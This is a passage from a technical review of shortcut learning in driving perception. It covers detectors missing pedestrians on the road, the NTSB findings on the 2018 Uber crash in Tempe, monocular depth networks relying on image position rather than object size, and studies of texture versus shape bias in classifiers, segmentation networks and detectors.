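None of these experiments directly tests whether detectors miss more people on the carriageway than on the pavement, which is the question that matters most for pedestrians. In the closest comparison, *PLoc*, Yang and Peng (2024) relabelled the pedestrians in ApolloScape, a set of street images from China, according to whether each person was on the road, and evaluated ten detectors on both groups.

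All ten detectors had a lower average precision (AP) for people on the road. The best detector, DDQ, scored 6.6 on a scale of 100 for people on the road and 12.0 for everyone else. The gap was very small for RetinaNet (4.1 against 4.3) and Deformable DETR (3.0 against 3.1). AP was also lower for people on the road when Yang and Peng counted only those who appeared large in the image (16.4 against 26.2 for DDQ), so small size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

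These results are weak evidence that detectors miss more people on the road, because AP also depends on false alarms and on how common each group is. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 people on the pavement and 90 of 100 on the road, with 100 false alarms for each group. It misses 10% of people in both places, so recall is 90% for each group, but precision is 900 / (900 + 100) = 90% on the pavement and 90 / (90 + 100) = 47% on the road. AP would therefore be lower for people on the road.

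The paper also does not report how often people in each group were partly hidden, or whether the detectors had to label each person's group. If they did, a correct box with the wrong label would count as an error. The scores are so low that the gap may not carry over to a detector good enough to use in a car.

No published study appears to compare recall for people on the carriageway and on the pavement who are matched by distance, size and visibility. It is plausible, but unproven, that detectors miss people on the carriageway because of where they are. For vehicles in unusual places, such as a car lying on its side or standing across a pavement, there seems to be no comparison even as rough as Yang and Peng's.

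### The Tempe crash and a design assumption

People sometimes cite a fatal crash as an example of this kind of failure. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to an investigation document quoted by Fortune (2019), "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

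The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described the system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system used radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned according to its class. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

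| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along that lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
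| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but each time it relabelled her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. When it finally identified the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB named the distracted safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

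Accounts differ on what part the missing crosswalk played. According to an earlier NTSB document quoted by Streetsblog (2019), the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" at a place without a crosswalk. That sounds as if context overrode appearance. In the final NTSB report, the crosswalk affects only path prediction. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and tracking their speed. This rule did not apply directly to Herzberg, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

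The crash therefore does not demonstrate a learned shortcut. Engineers wrote the rules about goals and about discarding positions, whereas a network learns a shortcut from patterns in its training data. The NTSB's timeline also attributes the classifications to radar and lidar, not to a camera-based detector. A learned dependence may still have made the labels unstable, for example if the training data contained few people pushing bicycles across open road. To test for a dependence on crosswalks, investigators would have to change only the crosswalk in the recorded scene and see whether the classification changed.

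Both kinds of failure are functional insufficiencies, but developers have to look for them differently. The rule that discarded earlier positions was part of Uber's own design, so its engineers could find it there, and they changed it after the crash. A trained detector contains no written rule that cars belong on roads, so developers have to run experiments to find out whether it relies on the road to detect cars.

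## Judging distance by image position instead of size

The road affects where a network places a car as well as whether it finds one. A driving system needs the distance to each road user, which a box drawn on the image does not give. Monocular 3D detectors predict a three-dimensional box, with its position in metres, from a single image. One image contains no direct measurement of depth, so the network must infer it from cues. On a road, the most useful are an object's size in the image and its ground contact point, the image position where the object meets the road.

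### Two ways to calculate distance

A camera shows things smaller in proportion to their distance. An object H metres tall and Z metres away covers h = fH / Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Rearranging this gives the size formula:

Z = fH / h

To use it, a network needs the object's real height, which it can only guess from the kind of object it is.

The ground formula uses the height of the camera instead. On a flat road, every contact point is Y metres below the camera, where Y is the camera's height above the road. The horizon appears at the camera's own height, so the contact point lies y = fY / Z pixels below it, and therefore:

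Z = fY / y

Judging distance by image position works for any object, even a kind missing from the training data, as long as the road is flat and the network has access to the camera's height and the position of the horizon.

Suppose the focal length is 720 pixels, the camera is 1.65 m above the road, and a car 1.5 m tall is 20 m away. The car covers 720 × 1.5 / 20 = 54 pixels vertically, and the point where it touches the road is 720 × 1.65 / 20 = 59.4 pixels below the horizon. Solving either equation for distance gives 20 m.

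The two methods react differently to errors. If the camera tilts by 1 degree, everything in the image moves up or down by about 12.6 pixels. A network that still assumes the old horizon would place the car 46.8 or 72.0 pixels below it instead of 59.4, and would estimate its distance as 25.4 m or 16.5 m. The car's height in pixels hardly changes, so the size formula still gives about 20 m. The same tilt causes a much larger position-based error at long range, because the error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

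| True distance | Contact point below horizon | Ground formula, camera tilted 1° down | Ground formula, camera tilted 1° up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 118.8 pixels | 11.2 m | 9.0 m |
| 20 m | 59.4 pixels | 25.4 m | 16.5 m |
| 40 m | 29.7 pixels | 69.3 m | 28.1 m |

Downward tilt is more dangerous than upward tilt. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so a ground formula that doesn't correct for tilt would overestimate the distance to the vehicle ahead when that distance matters most.

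The size formula also has a weakness, because it misjudges the distance to objects of unusual size. A child 1.2 m tall and 20 m away is 43.2 pixels tall in the image. A network that assumed an adult height of 1.75 m would place the child at 29.2 m, while the ground formula would still give 20 m.

### Cars with conflicting cues

To find out which cue networks use, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested four depth-estimation networks. These are not detectors, because they return a distance for every pixel and no boxes. The researchers cut cars out of KITTI street images and pasted them into empty lanes in other KITTI images. They then simulated distances from one to three times the original, in steps of 0.1. A car at twice the distance should be half as large, and its contact point should be half as far below the horizon. They made three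 sets of images:

- **Position and size.** Both cues changed together, as they would on a real road.
- **Position only.** The car moved towards the horizon but kept its original size.
- **Size only.** The car shrank, but its contact point stayed in the same place.

When both cues changed, three of the networks estimated the distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still roughly tracked the distance, though three overestimated it somewhat and one underestimated it. When only the size changed, none of the networks' estimates changed. A car drawn at a third of its original size got the same distance estimate as before, provided its tyres touched the road at the same point.

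Size still had some influence, since the estimates became less accurate when size and position conflicted. MonoDepth, the network studied most closely, also gave more scattered estimates.

An earlier version of the paper covered only MonoDepth. The conference version adds three networks that were trained in different ways, such as on video or on a mix of labelled and unlabelled images. All four behaved similarly, which Van Dijk and de Croon take as a sign that the reliance on image position does not depend strongly on the architecture or training method. They did not establish its cause. One possible cause is that the camera position varied little in the training data, since KITTI's camera was fixed to one car. Another is the convolutional design, which handles a shifted object more easily than a rescaled one.

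### Partial correction for a tilted camera

A network that judges distance by image position must correct for camera tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon compared the horizon implied by MonoDepth's distance estimates along the road with the true horizon, obtained from lidar. The slope between the two was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the network followed the true horizon completely and 0 that it did not respond to camera tilt at all.

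The horizon in these images moved by only about 10 pixels in either direction, so van Dijk and de Croon also cropped images at different heights to imitate tilts of 2 to 3 degrees. In the earlier version of the paper, they report a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth in this test. The other three networks also underestimated the shift, and all four underestimated sideways tilt.

If a network corrected 71% of the 1-degree tilt in the example above, it would place the car at 21.3 m or 18.8 m, which is much better than 25.4 m or 16.5 m. This may be too optimistic, because the slopes describe the road surface, and the cropping also changed the estimated distances of obstacles. Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that the networks use an obstacle's position in the image rather than its distance from the horizon. If so, correcting the road estimate may not fully correct the car's distance.

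### Objects without a dark lower edge

The ground formula should work for any object, but a network can only apply it to objects that it separates from the road. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog into street images, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where the objects were. Both appeared in the map once they had a black shadow underneath, although the map showed the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

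Further edits to the images support the idea that the network relies on a shadow. MonoDepth still detected a car with its middle removed, but not one without its side and bottom edges. It also detected triangles that resembled nothing on a road, and placed them according to their lowest point. In a test on 60 backgrounds, a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick kept the average distance error below 10% of the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge with about the same contrast against the road did not work.

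Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so a dark edge is a reliable sign of a car in that dataset. The edge is still a spurious feature, because a solid obstacle may not cast a dark shadow. In this test, the network treated the dog and the fridge as road, which is a worse error than misjudging their distance. These tests covered only MonoDepth, and the fridge and dog are single examples.

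### Detectors respond to size

Networks newer than MonoDepth behave differently. In *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, Mortimer (2023) repeated the experiments on MonoDepth and on DPT, a transformer, and DPT did much better on a number of them.

*Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lian, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested two monocular 3D detectors, CenterNet and M3D-RPN, by varying the size and position of pasted cars. The estimated distance changed with both cues, especially size, so the finding that networks ignore size does not extend to these detectors. This may be because 3D detectors learn the real dimensions of cars from their labels, and the size formula needs those dimensions.

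Using both cues did not make the detectors reliable. When Lian and colleagues pasted cars into images at the correct size for their position, M3D-RPN's AP fell from 54.3 to 35.2 and CenterNet's from 49.9 to 36.2. Most of the error came from the distance estimates. When the team replaced every prediction except distance with its true value, AP on the pasted cars was still only 43.3 and 42.3, compared with 83.4 and 82.0 when they replaced everything except the car's dimensions. Pasting itself may have caused some of the loss, as in other transplant tests, but the detectors also did worse on whole images that the team had rescaled or cropped.

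### Moving the camera up or down

A detector trained at one camera height may fail when the camera is mounted higher or lower. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this with images from the CARLA simulator, which can show the same streets from the height of a small delivery robot, a car or a truck. They trained GUP Net, a monocular 3D detector, only at car height. Its AP for 3D boxes was 53.82 at that height, 9.46 with the camera 0.70 m lower, and 7.23 with the camera 0.76 m higher.

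The score counts a box as correct only if its 3D IoU with the true box is at least 0.7. For a car 4 m long seen from behind, a distance error of about 0.7 m is enough to make the box fail, even if everything else is right. With a threshold of 0.5, AP fell less steeply, from 76.47 to 41.66 and 40.97. Replacing the predicted distances with the true ones raised the scores at the 0.7 threshold to 34.82 and 39.03, a bigger improvement than correcting any other single property of the boxes.

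GUP Net placed cars 0.63 m too near on average from the higher camera and 0.53 m too far from the lower one. Reliance on position would produce this pattern, because raising the camera moves every contact point down the image, where nearer cars used to be. But GUP Net must also use other information, probably including size. If it used only the ground formula with the old camera height, raising the camera by 0.76 m would shrink every estimated distance by about a third, which is far more than 0.63 m for most cars on a road.

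CHARM3R is a modification that makes the detector estimate each distance twice:

1. The detector predicts the distance directly from the image, as before.
2. It also predicts where the bottom centre of the car's 3D box lies in the image, and applies the ground formula with the camera's actual height.
3. It returns the average of the two distances.

Kumar and colleagues chose a simple average because the errors of the two estimates had opposite signs. A version of the detector that used only the ground formula placed cars 0.55 m too far away with the higher camera and 0.80 m too near with the lower one. Averaging the two estimates brought the mean error to within 0.1 m of zero at both heights. The table shows the effect on AP.

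| Version of GUP Net | 0.70 m lower | Car height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate only | 9.46 | 53.82 | 7.23 |
| Ground formula only | 0.98 | 26.61 | 5.39 |
| Simple average (CHARM3R) | 19.45 | 55.68 | 27.33 |
| Average with learned weights | 8.25 | 56.49 | 9.53 |
| Direct estimate, trained at the test height | 70.96 | 53.82 | 62.25 |

The learned weights did best at the training height and lost almost all their benefit at other heights. Training at car height did not favor a combination that would also work at different heights. The last row shows that images from the other heights are not hard in themselves. CHARM3R closes only part of the gap, because a mean error near zero can hide large errors in both directions on individual cars.

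### An error in the proof

Kumar and colleagues also offer a proof that the ground formula must overestimate distance when the camera rises. The proof does not hold. Suppose the camera rises by ΔY. The contact point moves down by fΔY / Z pixels, so the new estimate is:

estimate = f(Y + ΔY) / (y + fΔY / Z)

The proof drops fΔY / Z from the denominator, on the grounds that ΔY is small compared with the distance Z, but keeps ΔY in the numerator. Since y = fY / Z, the two terms change the denominator and numerator by the same proportion, ΔY / Y. With both terms kept, the denominator equals f(Y + ΔY) / Z and the estimate is exactly Z, so the ground formula has no bias at any camera height.

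For the car at 20 m, raising the camera from 1.65 m to 2.41 m moves the contact point from 59.4 to 86.8 pixels below the horizon. The ground formula gives 720 × 2.41 / 86.8 = 20 m. Without the dropped term, it gives 720 × 2.41 / 59.4 = 29.2 m. The theorem therefore predicts a 9.2 m error for this car, while the measured average error over all cars was 0.55 m.

These detectors showed the opposite trends in one simulator, but geometry does not guarantee the same trends elsewhere. They may arise because the network misplaces the contact point. If a network trained at one camera height does not move its predicted contact point far enough when the camera rises, the ground formula will give distances that are too large. The same error would make distances too small when the camera is lower, which matches the measurements. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

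A test on real images also suggests caution. The team trained GUP Net on nuScenes, a driving dataset with the camera 1.51 m above the ground, and tested it on CODa, which a robot recorded on a university campus from 0.75 m. CHARM3R raised AP for cars on CODa from 0.02 to 0.30 at an IoU of 0.5, while a detector trained on CODa reached 28.56. On nuScenes, CHARM3R lowered AP from 18.42 to 14.80. The two datasets differ in much more than camera height, so these results do not show how much height contributed to the near-total failure on CODa.

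### What newer vision models know and use

Recent general-purpose vision models contain more information about depth than MonoDepth's behaviour would suggest. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 vision models by training small networks, called probes, to solve six tasks using only a model's internal features. Locating the horizon tested the position cue, and identifying which of two objects was larger in reality tested the size cue. DepthAnythingv2, built for depth estimation, did best on average, and DINOv2, which learned from images without depth labels, was also among the top five. Models that did well on these tasks also tended to be better at estimating depth.

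A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it to judge distance. Studies of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, show that the gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses can be large. These models are not detectors either, and most of the test images do not show roads.

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, took questions about which of two objects is closer and grouped them by whether the farther object appeared higher in the image. In the benchmark EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in 80.9% of cases and clearly lower in 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model they tested, answered 73.3% of questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was clearly lower.

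More training data did not always reduce reliance on position. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2 million examples of spatial reasoning raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9% when the farther object was higher in the image, but lowered it from 32.6% to 24.0% when the farther object was lower. Accuracy across both groups rose from about 52% to 57%, so the benchmark score improved even though the model became more dependent on position. On another benchmark, the same amount of data almost eliminated the accuracy gap between the two groups for a different model, NVILA-Lite-2B.

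Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, separated image position from size in computer-rendered scenes and tested eleven models from five families. Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 94.4% of scenes where both cues agreed with the true depth, 50.2% where size was misleading, and 42.8% where position was misleading. Guessing would give 50%. Misleading position lowered accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models.

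They then trained a probe on the features of the two objects in each scene. In the scenes with misleading position, the probe identified the closer object 99.0% of the time, although the model's own answers were right only 42.8% of the time. Strengthening the signal the probe used raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%, so the information could affect its answers. The method worked less well on photographs and made two of the models worse.

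In the indoor photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in position. The larger one was closer in only 58.1% of the pairs with a clear difference in size. Position is therefore the more useful cue for a model trained on such pictures to learn. It is probably even more useful on roads, because nearly everything a car must avoid stands on the same surface.

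### When position is a sound cue

Image position differs from most spurious features because, with a calibrated camera and a flat road, geometry guarantees its link with distance. Under these conditions, the ground formula is correct for every object that touches the road, including children and vehicles of unusual size. The formula becomes a shortcut when a network applies it where either condition fails. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the operational design domain includes such situations.

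A change in the road's gradient makes the distance estimate wrong, but a constant gradient does not, because the camera tilts with the car and the road still forms a single plane. If the road ahead climbs so that a car 20 m away stands 0.3 m above the plane of the road under the camera, the formula gives 20 × 1.65 / (1.65 − 0.3) = 24.4 m. Kumar and colleagues describe a way to predict the slope at each pixel, but did not test it.

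Using a detector on a taller vehicle changes the camera height Y, and a heavy load in the boot tilts the camera. If developers measure these changes, they can correct the ground formula for them. They cannot directly correct a network whose weights encode the old camera position, and MonoDepth's slopes of 0.60 and 0.71 show that such a network may adjust only partly by itself.

**Raised or hidden lower edges.** If the lowest visible point of an object is e metres above the road, the ground formula multiplies its distance by Y / (Y − e). If a parked car hides the lowest 0.6 m of a pedestrian 10 m away, a network that treats the lowest visible part of the person as the contact point would estimate 15.7 m. For the side of a trailer 20 m away with its lower edge 1 m above the road, it would estimate 51 m. If the lowest visible point is at camera height or above, the formula gives no usable distance.

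All three conditions occur on ordinary roads, and the pedestrian behind the parked car is among the people a driving system most needs to locate correctly. These conditions have little effect on the size formula if the network can infer the object's full height from the visible part. A system that calculates both distances could therefore treat a large disagreement as a warning. CHARM3R averages the two distances, which hides the disagreement, because 15 m and 25 m give the same result as two estimates of 20 m.

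## Texture, colour and shape

A detector may rely on an object's own surface, which background swaps can't test. Texture is the fine, repeating pattern of a surface, such as fur, brick or woven cloth. It may identify a class well in one dataset and poorly elsewhere. A snow-covered car, for example, keeps roughly its usual shape but loses the look of paint and glass. Most of the evidence on texture comes from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and researchers now interpret that evidence differently than they did in 2018.

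### The cue-conflict test

In a cue conflict, two cues in the same image point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built a test from such images:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures. The 16 categories included cars, trucks and bicycles, but not people.
2. They kept only images that all four of their test networks classified correctly.
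3. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with elephant skin.
4. They asked people and networks to assign each image to one of the 16 categories.

The score counts how often the answer matched the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Geirhos and colleagues showed people and four neural networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such networks recognise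 objects mainly by texture. Brendel and Bethge showed that local patterns are enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs.

The preference depends on the training data. Training ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar change without paintings. Standard training uses random crops, which often cut off an object's outline. Larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training together raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

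### Flaws in the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three flaws in the design:

- **Mixed cues.** The repainted surfaces carry colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so a "texture" answer may rest on something else.
- **Texture in the background.** Style transfer covers the whole image, which gives the texture category far more area than the shape category.
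- **Answer buttons.** People chose from icons showing the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

An experiment in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection. Removing the background texture while leaving the object as it was raised the networks' shape-bias scores, even though the networks themselves were unchanged.

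Another weakness of the formula is that it ignores every answer that matches neither cue. In Hermann and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%, which leaves out the 39.9% of images where it named neither. A network that recognised a tenth as many shapes and textures would get the same score.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often can't identify the textures in cue-conflict images. Participants' agreement about the textures was 0.29, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate images. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the old one, where 0.5 means no preference. The new categories were chosen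 for having either a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, or a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry, so the even balance may not hold for cars or people.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network may rely on texture when it conflicts with shape, yet classify ordinary photographs almost as well without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, and 20 people took the same test with written labels instead of icons.

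They removed global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which leaves parts such as a wheel or a face mostly intact. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up these parts, removing local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. The table shows accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

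| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than with reduced texture. The same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe, so convolution itself is not the cause. But the newer EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, while CLIP, which learned from captioned images, did as well as people.

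The comparison between texture and local shape is somewhat unfair. The team found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the comparison left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 20%. The shuffle also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which may reduce networks' accuracy more than people's. The team chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may also have affected the results.

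Standard classifiers still tend to classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, measured a shape bias of 34% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Many networks also depend on small details much more than people do. But there is no longer good evidence that the design of convolutional networks makes them prefer texture, or that they mainly need texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

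Lu and colleagues also raised the shape bias to 90% by imitating how human sight develops. Their training images started out blurred, pale and low in contrast, and gradually became clearer. A milder version reached 70% and improved ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. The cue-conflict score is disputed, so the results on images with abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes are more persuasive. The strongest version identified 36.2% of these shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. These were all classification tests.

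### Separating the cues in street scenes

A street image contains many objects, so a single shape or texture label for the whole image makes little sense. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) instead made two altered versions of each Cityscapes image and tested segmentation networks on both.

The shape version uses edge-enhancing diffusion, which repeatedly spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, so fine patterns fade while outlines remain. The texture version uses Voronoi shuffling. The team divides the image into irregular cells by scattering 32 random points and assigning each pixel to the nearest one. They then fill each cell with a piece from a random place in the same image and move the correct labels along with the pixels. This preserves small patterns but cuts up most objects.

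Let Q_S be a network's score on the diffused images, Q_T its score on the shuffled images, and Q_O its score on the originals. Each score is the mean IoU over all classes. With s and t as the averages of Q_S and Q_T over all the networks tested, the two measures are:

shape bias S = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

robustness R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 Q_O)

The table gives results for five of the 23 networks, with mean IoU in per cent.

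| Network | Original | Diffused (shape) | Shuffled (texture) | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, convolutional | 77.9 | 15.4 | 36.6 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mask2Former, convolutional | 80.8 | 21.1 | 32.1 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Mask2Former, transformer | 83.5 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| SegFormer, transformer | 81.9 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| SETR, transformer | 76.2 | 39.1 | 29.1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

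All five networks lost about half their score or more when either cue was missing. Without texture, the transformers performed much better than the convolutional networks. The two versions of Mask2Former differ mainly in their backbones, and the one with a transformer backbone scored almost twice as high on the diffused images.

S ranks a network within the group tested, and adding other networks to the group would change its value. An S above 0.5 does not mean that a network does better with shape than with texture. SegFormer has an S of 0.58, yet it scored slightly higher on the shuffled images than on the diffused ones. The published scores imply that t is about 1.4 times s, so the formula gives extra weight to results on the diffused images.

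Heinert and colleagues also checked which measure best predicts how well a network withstands noise, blur and changes of contrast. For image classifiers, the ranking by R correlated at 0.95 with the ranking by robustness. On Cityscapes, the correlation was 0.47 for R, 0.67 for S, and 0.76 for the score on the diffused images alone. In street scenes, networks that cope better without texture also seem to be more robust. Coping without texture may not be the cause, because the transformers were better at both and differ from the other networks in several ways.

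### Learning from a single cue

A trained network may not use a cue that it could have used. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks on versions of Cityscapes that contained only some of the cues, then tested them on the original images, or on grey versions if the networks had been trained on grey images. For the texture version, they filled each random cell with patches from a single class, such as road or vegetation. The table shows mean IoU in per cent.

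| Cues in the training images | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Shape and texture, in grey | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Shape, in grey | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Edge drawings | 13.4 | 11.3 |

Removing colour lowered the convolutional network's score by only one point when shape and texture were both present, but by 14 points when texture was absent. Colour is therefore informative in street scenes but mostly duplicates the other cues, which fits the small losses that Burgert and colleagues found with greyscale photographs. A network may still learn colour as a shortcut if colour is closely correlated with a class in the training data, as when experimenters deliberately add a colour to images of buses or trucks.

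The low score for edge drawings came mostly from the mismatch between drawings and photographs. When the team also converted the test images to edge drawings, the convolutional network reached 55.8%, so the low score does not mean that outlines contain little information. The mismatch probably lowered some of the other scores as well.

Shape mattered most for small objects and near the borders between objects. Within four pixels of a border, the network trained on shape and colour labelled 56.5% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 37.2% for the network trained on texture and colour. The texture network did best on large areas such as road and vegetation. These results suggest that a detector needs shape to find distant pedestrians and to place its bounding boxes accurately, although the experiment did not involve boxes.

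Texture was much more useful in the CARLA simulator, where the texture network reached 56.5%. The simulator uses a limited number of textures, so each one is a strong clue to an object's class. A network trained on such images is therefore more likely to learn texture as a shortcut than one trained on real streets.

### Training detectors on altered textures

If texture is an unreliable cue, varying it during training should help. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with the detector Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Replacing an ordinary backbone with one trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet images, then further on ordinary ones, raised AP from 70.7 to 75.1. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, repeated the comparison with a detector that started from a higher AP, and AP rose by only 0.1 points (78.9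 to 79.0).

Michaelis and colleagues then repainted the detector's own training images. They tested the resulting detectors on clean Cityscapes images, on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage such as noise and blur, and on images with dense artificial fog. The table gives AP.

| Training images | Clean | Damaged, average | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
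| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 |

Training on both original and repainted images raised AP on damaged images by 5 points and barely lowered it on clean ones. Training only on repainted images lowered AP on clean images by about 8 points, which suggests that ordinary textures help the detector, although repainting also changes colours and blurs small details.

The gains were much smaller on real changes in weather and light. For detectors trained on clear-weather images from BDD100k, a set of American driving videos, adding repainted images raised AP from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain and from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow. For detectors trained on daytime images, it raised AP at night from 21.5 to 22.5. Many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads, so they were not a hard test. Michaelis and colleagues did not measure whether the detectors relied more on shape after this training, so repainting may help simply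 because it adds variety.

Hönig, Thalhammer and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection*, rendered training images of industrial parts from 3D models and gave each part a random texture instead of a random plain colour. Unlike style transfer, this keeps the outlines and shadows accurate. They tested three detectors on real photographs of plain parts (the TLESS dataset) and metal parts (ITODD), once with standard data augmentation and once with a tuned version that made stronger random changes to colour, contrast and sharpness. Each cell shows AP after training with plain colours, followed by AP after training with random textures.

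| Parts and augmentation | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, standard | 20.2 → 70.1 | 23.1 → 69.5 | 52.6 → 79.7 |
| Plain, tuned | 80.5 → 77.9 | 78.4 → 74.1 | 80.2 → 80.6 |
| Metal, standard | 21.1 → 23.5 | 15.0 → 13.9 | 25.7 → 41.2 |
| Metal, tuned | 46.2 → 46.6 | 41.5 → 44.2 | 53.1 → 56.3 |

Random textures helped in nine of the twelve comparisons. In the other three, they hurt Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on plain parts with tuned augmentation, and RetinaNet on metal parts with standard augmentation. On plain parts, tuned augmentation alone improved Faster R-CNN more than random textures did, so the two methods seem to solve much the same problem. Reflections change the appearance of cars, as they do with the metal parts. But the parts in these datasets have little texture of their own, so a detector loses little by ignoring texture, which may not be true for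 road users.

### Pedestrians and vehicles

A recent driving experiment suggests that repainting training images helps less with pedestrians than with larger classes. Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing*, trained segmentation networks on images from the video game GTA5 and tested them on real street scenes from a near-infrared camera. For the convolutional network DeepLabV3+, repainting the training images raised mean IoU from 21.6% to 41.6%. The best version, which repainted only parts of each image and used an image generator to imitate the infrared camera, reached 50.4%. Road, sky and vegetation were among the classes that gained most. People were among those that gained least, which the team links to their small size and rarity in the data.

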